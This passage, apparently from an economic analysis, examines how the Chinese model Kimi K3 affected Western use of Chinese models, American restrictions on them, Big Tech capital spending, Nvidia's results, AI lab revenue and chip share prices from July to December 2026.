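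Others were alarmed. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, called K3's first place on Arena "concerning", and that the hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman agreed. Sacks was also arguing for lighter regulation of American AI, and a strong Chinese rival helped his case. K3 could well have surprised many investors without surprising specialists. DeepSeek had done the same, after its cost figure went largely unnoticed for a month.

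### Who was using Chinese models

In the week of K3's launch, the five most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace all came from Chinese companies: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) counts only the tokens that developers send through its service. It therefore leaves out direct sales by the labs, people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies that run open models themselves. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a technology show, put OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at 1% to 2%.

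Counting tokens also favours cheap models. At July's blended prices, $100 bought about 556 million tokens from V4 Pro, 43 million from K3 and 13 million from Fable 5. A company that spent the same amount on each would appear to use V4 Pro 43 times as much as Fable 5.

Individual companies provide better evidence that American businesses will use Chinese models. The food delivery company DoorDash was giving "lower-level work" to Kimi, and DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, told Fortune that the results were better and cheaper. Coinbase and Shopify had used Chinese open models, including an earlier Kimi, to cut costs, according to TechCentral.ie. The start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek.

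The company behind Cursor, a popular American programming tool, acknowledged in March that the tool's Composer 2 agent ran on Kimi K2.5. Cursor's customers might not know that they are using a Chinese model, and OpenRouter would not count their tokens if Cursor ran the model itself. Public rankings could therefore understate Western use of Chinese models as well as overstate it.

These companies chose earlier Chinese models that were much cheaper than K3. A small model can do routine work like DoorDash's for a fraction of K3's price, and thezvi expected that K3 would not replace small models or win many direct contests against the best closed ones. To take revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, Moonshot had to win more demanding work, and companies may be more reluctant to rely on a Chinese developer for that.

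K3 could put pressure on prices even if few companies switched to it. A large customer can bargain for a discount from OpenAI by threatening to move to K3. The threat works only if OpenAI believes that the law and the customer's own security staff would allow the switch.

### American restrictions

Khan thought the American government was increasingly unlikely to let Western companies rely mainly on Chinese open models, because an adversary could gain control of technology they depended on. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 officials had considered several ways to prevent this. The Commerce Department could add Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence. Security agencies could publish a warning about Chinese models. The White House could let American companies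 host the models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

The administration paused these measures after some officials objected to their effect on markets, Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. In June 2026, a panel of government departments approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

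K3 revived the debate over Chinese models. In July the Commerce Department said it was investigating Moonshot and other Chinese firms over their use of American chips, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that run open-source models, took the other side. He said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

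By early August the White House had agreed a framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework stated that it did not restrict open models after their release, and officials were negotiating limits on Chinese models separately, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

The clearest restriction was on DeepSeek. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, including other companies' products built with them. The department signed the order on 24 July, eight days after K3's launch, but did not publish it until 20 October. The order applied to DeepSeek and its affiliates, and private companies could still use their models. But a business that sells software to the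 government would have a reason to avoid DeepSeek, and perhaps other Chinese developers in case they were restricted next.

In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips. KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reported that the rules restricted remote use of advanced American chips, which Chinese developers can rent in other countries to train models. They could slow the development of Moonshot's next model, but they do not stop American companies from running K3.

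By early December, Khan's prediction had therefore come true only for government agencies and DeepSeek. The administration had apparently not barred private companies from using K3. A complete ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can keep a copy of the weights, but officials could still discourage large companies, which have more to lose from breaking a rule.

Beijing was also considering limits on China's most advanced models, possibly including their open release, according to a Reuters report cited by Transformer. Transformer expected Chinese companies to stop publishing the weights of their best models fairly soon. On 17 July, however, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China would continue to encourage open source.

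### Later use

Seven companies offered K3 on OpenRouter when its weights came out, and Artificial Analysis later listed 11 selling access to it. By then, Artificial Analysis was advising customers to consider K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, instead.

Later usage figures again come mainly from OpenRouter, which does not separate Western companies from its other customers. In a weekly table from after K3.1 Pro's release in late October, K3.1 Pro ranked ninth with 3.92 trillion tokens, and K3 was not in the top ten, according to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had about the same use, at 3.89 trillion, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a little under twice as much. Customers sent almost 15 times as many tokens to the latest version of DeepSeek's small V4.1 Flash as to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had found a market for an expensive Chinese model, but most of the Chinese lead on OpenRouter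 still came from cheap ones.

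## What happened to spending, profits and chip shares afterwards

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft each published results twice between K3's announcement and December. Their spending rose to a record, and Nvidia's sales rose too. If K3 had made AI data centres less worth building, the four companies should have started planning for fewer. Chip shares recovered by the end of September but then fell again, and in early December they were below their lowest close of July.

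### Capital spending

After their results in late July, all four companies confirmed their plans for 2026 and said they would spend more in 2027, according to White, in *Semiconductor Stocks Rebound to Lead Stock Recovery*. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 22% more than in the second, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. In this table, Microsoft's growth is an estimate worked back from the total:

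| | 2026 forecast, January | 2026 forecast, July | 2026 forecast, October | Third-quarter capex | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn | $78.7bn | +118% |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn | +114% |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn | +80% |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn | $45.2bn | about +30% |
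| Total | over $640bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn | $210bn | +84% |

Most of the increase in the forecasts came before K3. The four companies' plans had already reached $725 billion after their first-quarter results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Alphabet raised its forecast by $15 billion on 22 July, from the $180–190 billion that Fortune (2026) reported in April. But that was only six days after K3's announcement, probably too soon for the model to have influenced a budget of that size.

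Microsoft is the only one of the four whose spending forecast fell. Techzine's *Quarterly results* gave it as $190 billion in April, but by July it was $175 billion. The two figures may not cover the same twelve months, because Microsoft's financial year ends in June. If they do, Microsoft cut its planned spending by 8% between April and late July, and K3 came out near the end of that period.

Microsoft's further cut of $5 billion in October had a clearer cause. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said other companies had been late in delivering capacity to Microsoft, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said. In Fitzgerald's and Chittum's accounts of the October results, none of the four companies gave cheap models as a reason to spend less.

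Fitzgerald reported that Meta expected to make its AI system Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But Meta still raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. It saw efficiency as a way to make Muse profitable, not as a reason to buy fewer chips.

The hyperscalers' customers also kept spending. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. Amazon thought its cloud business could grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. All three rates are above the 34% a year that Shipp and Beale had found in analysts' forecasts for the three businesses. The fear that cheap models would leave data centres empty had not come true by October.

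Third-quarter spending is a weak test of K3's effect, because companies commit to data centres years ahead. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for 2026. A hyperscaler that lost confidence in AI in July 2026 would probably still be receiving servers and finishing buildings well into 2027.

Forecasts for 2027 are a somewhat better test, because the companies could have toned them down after July. In April Alphabet's chief financial officer expected 2027 capex to "significantly increase", and in October the company still expected it to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thought the four companies would probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. They might have planned to spend even more without K3, but nobody can observe what they would have planned.

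### Orders for chips and memory

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion on 26 August and $115.8 billion on 17 November. The November figure was 103% higher than a year earlier. The company forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

That forecast implies growth of 12%, but the quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing. Weekly revenue would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion, after growing 20% in the previous quarter. Nvidia also expected its gross margin to fall from about 75% to 71–72%. But it did not seem to expect a lasting slowdown, since it raised its forecast of revenue growth for the financial year ending in January 2028 to about 75%, according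 to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

Nvidia's orders to its own suppliers are better evidence than its sales, because it placed many of them after K3. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion during the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia might have to pay for parts it couldn't use if demand for AI processors collapsed, so its managers would hardly have added $111 billion in commitments if they thought K3 had made their chips less necessary.

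Nvidia's sales also depended less on the hyperscalers than before. They bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter, while smaller cloud companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. This second group includes companies that host open models, so K3 may have added a little to these sales. But it also includes cloud companies that serve OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia does not report the two separately. Nvidia was also investing in open models, and had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish them.

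South Korea's exports are a useful guide to the memory market because Samsung and SK Hynix sell most of their chips abroad. The country exported a record $121.6 billion of goods in November, twice as much as a year earlier, because chip exports rose sharply, according to *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (Lee, 2026). In July, Matt Bryson of Wedbush had expected any cut in hyperscalers' spending to affect memory prices almost at once. Such strong exports make a collapse in those prices unlikely, although memory makers sell partly on contracts whose prices change slowly.

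Expensive memory also means that capex figures overstate how much computing the hyperscalers are adding. In April, Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its $190 billion spending forecast, about an eighth, to higher memory prices, Tom's Hardware reported. That $25 billion would buy no extra machines. At the time, Samsung expected the shortage of AI memory to get worse in 2027, according to Techzine.

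### The model developers' revenue

According to the July argument about prices, cloud companies would cut their orders only after OpenAI and Anthropic earned less than planned. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), citing a securities filing of 2 November. But its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. By those rates, revenue rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so the larger base does not fully explain the slowdown.

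Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, not lower prices for its models. It did not cut the price of its best public model until November. High prices for computing at short notice are evidence of a chip shortage, whereas investors in July had feared a glut.

OpenAI's results were closer to what those investors had feared. It ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its own target, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan gave no reason for the shortfall.

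Lower prices could be part of the reason, because OpenAI had cut the output price of its Sol line from $20 to $10 since August. But OpenAI also earns a lot from ChatGPT subscriptions, and it may have lost customers to Anthropic or Google. The revenue figure alone can't distinguish these causes, let alone isolate Moonshot's effect.

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue rose from about $100 billion in mid-2026 to $118 billion. Anthropic accounted for $68 billion of that, based on its third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI for $50 billion. Anthropic's shares closed at a record on 1 December, according to a headline listed beside 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨3%，报9916.56点* (2026), a market update from a Chinese business newspaper. The shares had not been trading for long, but the record fits poorly with the view that K3 had mainly damaged companies that sell models.

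Both labs had also promised to spend far more than they earned. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Most were for computing and infrastructure. The company can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep lending it money. Neither lab had publicly failed to meet a large contract by early December, so the most damaging step in the July argument remained untested.

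### Chip shares from August to December

Later moves in the SOX imply that it stood at about 12,400 on 15 July, the day before K3 appeared. The table compares later closes with that level and with the record of 14,634.72 on 22 June. The figures for July and 20 November are also calculated from percentage or point changes.

| 2026 | SOX close | Compared with 15 July | Compared with 22 June |
|---|---|---|---|
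| 29 July | about 10,400 | −16% | −29% |
| 31 July | about 11,270 | −9% | −23% |
| 30 September | 12,628.62 | +2% | −14% |
| 6 October | 13,217.82 | +7% | −10% |
| 16 October | 11,137.29 | −10% | −24% |
| 30 October | 10,688.80 | −14% | −27% |
| 20 November | about 8,409 | −32% | −43% |
| 30 November | 9,438.71 | −24% | −36% |
| 3 December | 10,002.29 | −19% | −32% |
| 4 December | 9,362.48 | −24% | −36% |

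Chip shares recovered quickly at first. A large American chip-stock fund gained 14% in the four sessions to 4 August, White reported, and the S&P 500 closed at a record that day. On 11 August the SOX traded as high as 12,117.63, about 2% below its level before K3. The recovery was about as fast as the one in 2025, when Nvidia's shares regained nearly all their losses within four weeks of the DeepSeek crash.

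Chip shares fell again in mid-August, for a different reason. Vested Finance's *Market Summary* (2026) reports that by 19 August South Korean shares had dropped 5.5%, and Samsung and SK Hynix more than 7%, and attributes the falls to higher bond yields. When bonds pay more, investors value distant profits less. A dollar of profit ten years away is worth about 68 cents today at an interest rate of 4%, but only 61 cents at 5%. Shares whose prices depend on many years of growth therefore tend to fall the most when yields rise, even if the companies' orders hold up.

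The SOX was back above its pre-K3 level by the end of September, and on 6 October it was within 10% of its record. It then fell for the next eight sessions, losing 15.7%, as EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026) reported. The S&P 500 lost only 1.6% between 6 and 19 October, so investors were again worried about chipmakers in particular. One fall in AI shares that month followed the report that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than people had believed.

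On 5 November the SOX lost 12.25% in one session, about twice what it had lost over the two sessions after K3's announcement. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) attributed the fall to fears that Democratic victories in the midterm elections would lead to tighter limits on building data centres. The fear about K3 in July had been almost the reverse, that technology companies would no longer want so many data centres.

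Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive before the November results. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the SOX rose 14.03% when the board reinstated him on 23 November, then fell 7.88% the next day. An index that can move this much on news about one executive is a poor measure of the long-term effect of a single AI model.

The SOX lost 25% over October and November. Ehsan (2026) found in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that this was the first time since 2008 that the index had fallen by more than 10% in two consecutive months. Nvidia's shares fell 25.45% in November, to $152.55, the same month the company reported record revenue and raised its outlook.

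Investors must therefore have become less willing to pay for Nvidia's profits. At the end of October its shares cost about $205, or 21 times annualized earnings from the latest reported quarter. By the end of November they cost only 14 times annualized earnings, which were higher in the newly reported quarter. A lower multiple makes sense if investors doubt that the profits will last. The November results could not settle that doubt, because they covered only one quarter.

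South Korean shares did no better. The KOSPI closed at 5,284.58 on 1 December. *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500* (Lee, 2026) reported that the index rose for a sixth session in a row on 3 December, to 5,518.27. That was still 19% below its last close before K3 and slightly below its lowest close of July. Hopes that the authorities would use a fund to support the market contributed to the rise. *KOSPI pares 3% intraday gain as Nvidia CEO's testimony weighs* (Park, 2026) reported that investors' caution before Huang's Senate testimony about Nvidia chips diverted to China held the index back on 2 December.

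On 4 December the SOX fell 6.4%, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Nvidia had also said it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Ehsan pointed out that chip orders ultimately depend on AI revenue. In July investors had worried that a rival might cause a shortfall in AI labs' revenue, but the December news was of an actual shortfall at a lab.

Nvidia's shares passed their pre-DeepSeek price in June 2025, roughly twenty weeks after the crash. Twenty weeks after K3, the SOX was about a quarter below its pre-K3 level. Comparing one company with an index is imprecise, and K3 is not the obvious cause of the difference, since the SOX had already recovered once before the autumn falls. Nvidia's shares also fell heavily in the spring of 2025 because of tariffs. Neither later fall is strong evidence of whether investors had been right to fear the Chinese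 models.

### Cash flow and borrowing

The fear that technology companies could not afford their spending proved better founded than the fear that they would stop spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the four hyperscalers had combined free cash flow of $62 billion in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and the cost of stocking up to sell its own AI processors.

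Investors reacted differently to the four companies' results. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, and Amazon's fell about 7% after its own. Microsoft's rose about 4%, Chittum reported. Capital spending was only part of the reason for the two falls, because both Alphabet and Amazon had missed forecasts for revenue and earnings. Alphabet's investors also worried that AI was drawing people away from Google's search engine, whose revenue growth had slowed from 17% to 12% in a quarter.

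These results partly match what Torsten Slok of Apollo had predicted in early July. He expected AI revenue to arrive late, forcing hyperscalers to borrow more to pay their bills as they came due. They did run short of cash, but their cloud revenue was growing quickly, and the shortage came mainly from how fast they were building.

In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. At an illustrative interest rate of 5%, they would owe $15 billion a year in interest on $300 billion, whether or not customers use the data centres.

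The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought this made stress in one part of the industry more likely to spread. Investors had worried about circular financing before K3 and still did four months later, when few people blamed Moonshot for falling chip shares. The Bank also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite their recent falls. At the end of November the SOX was more than a third below its June record but still 33% higher than at the start of the year.
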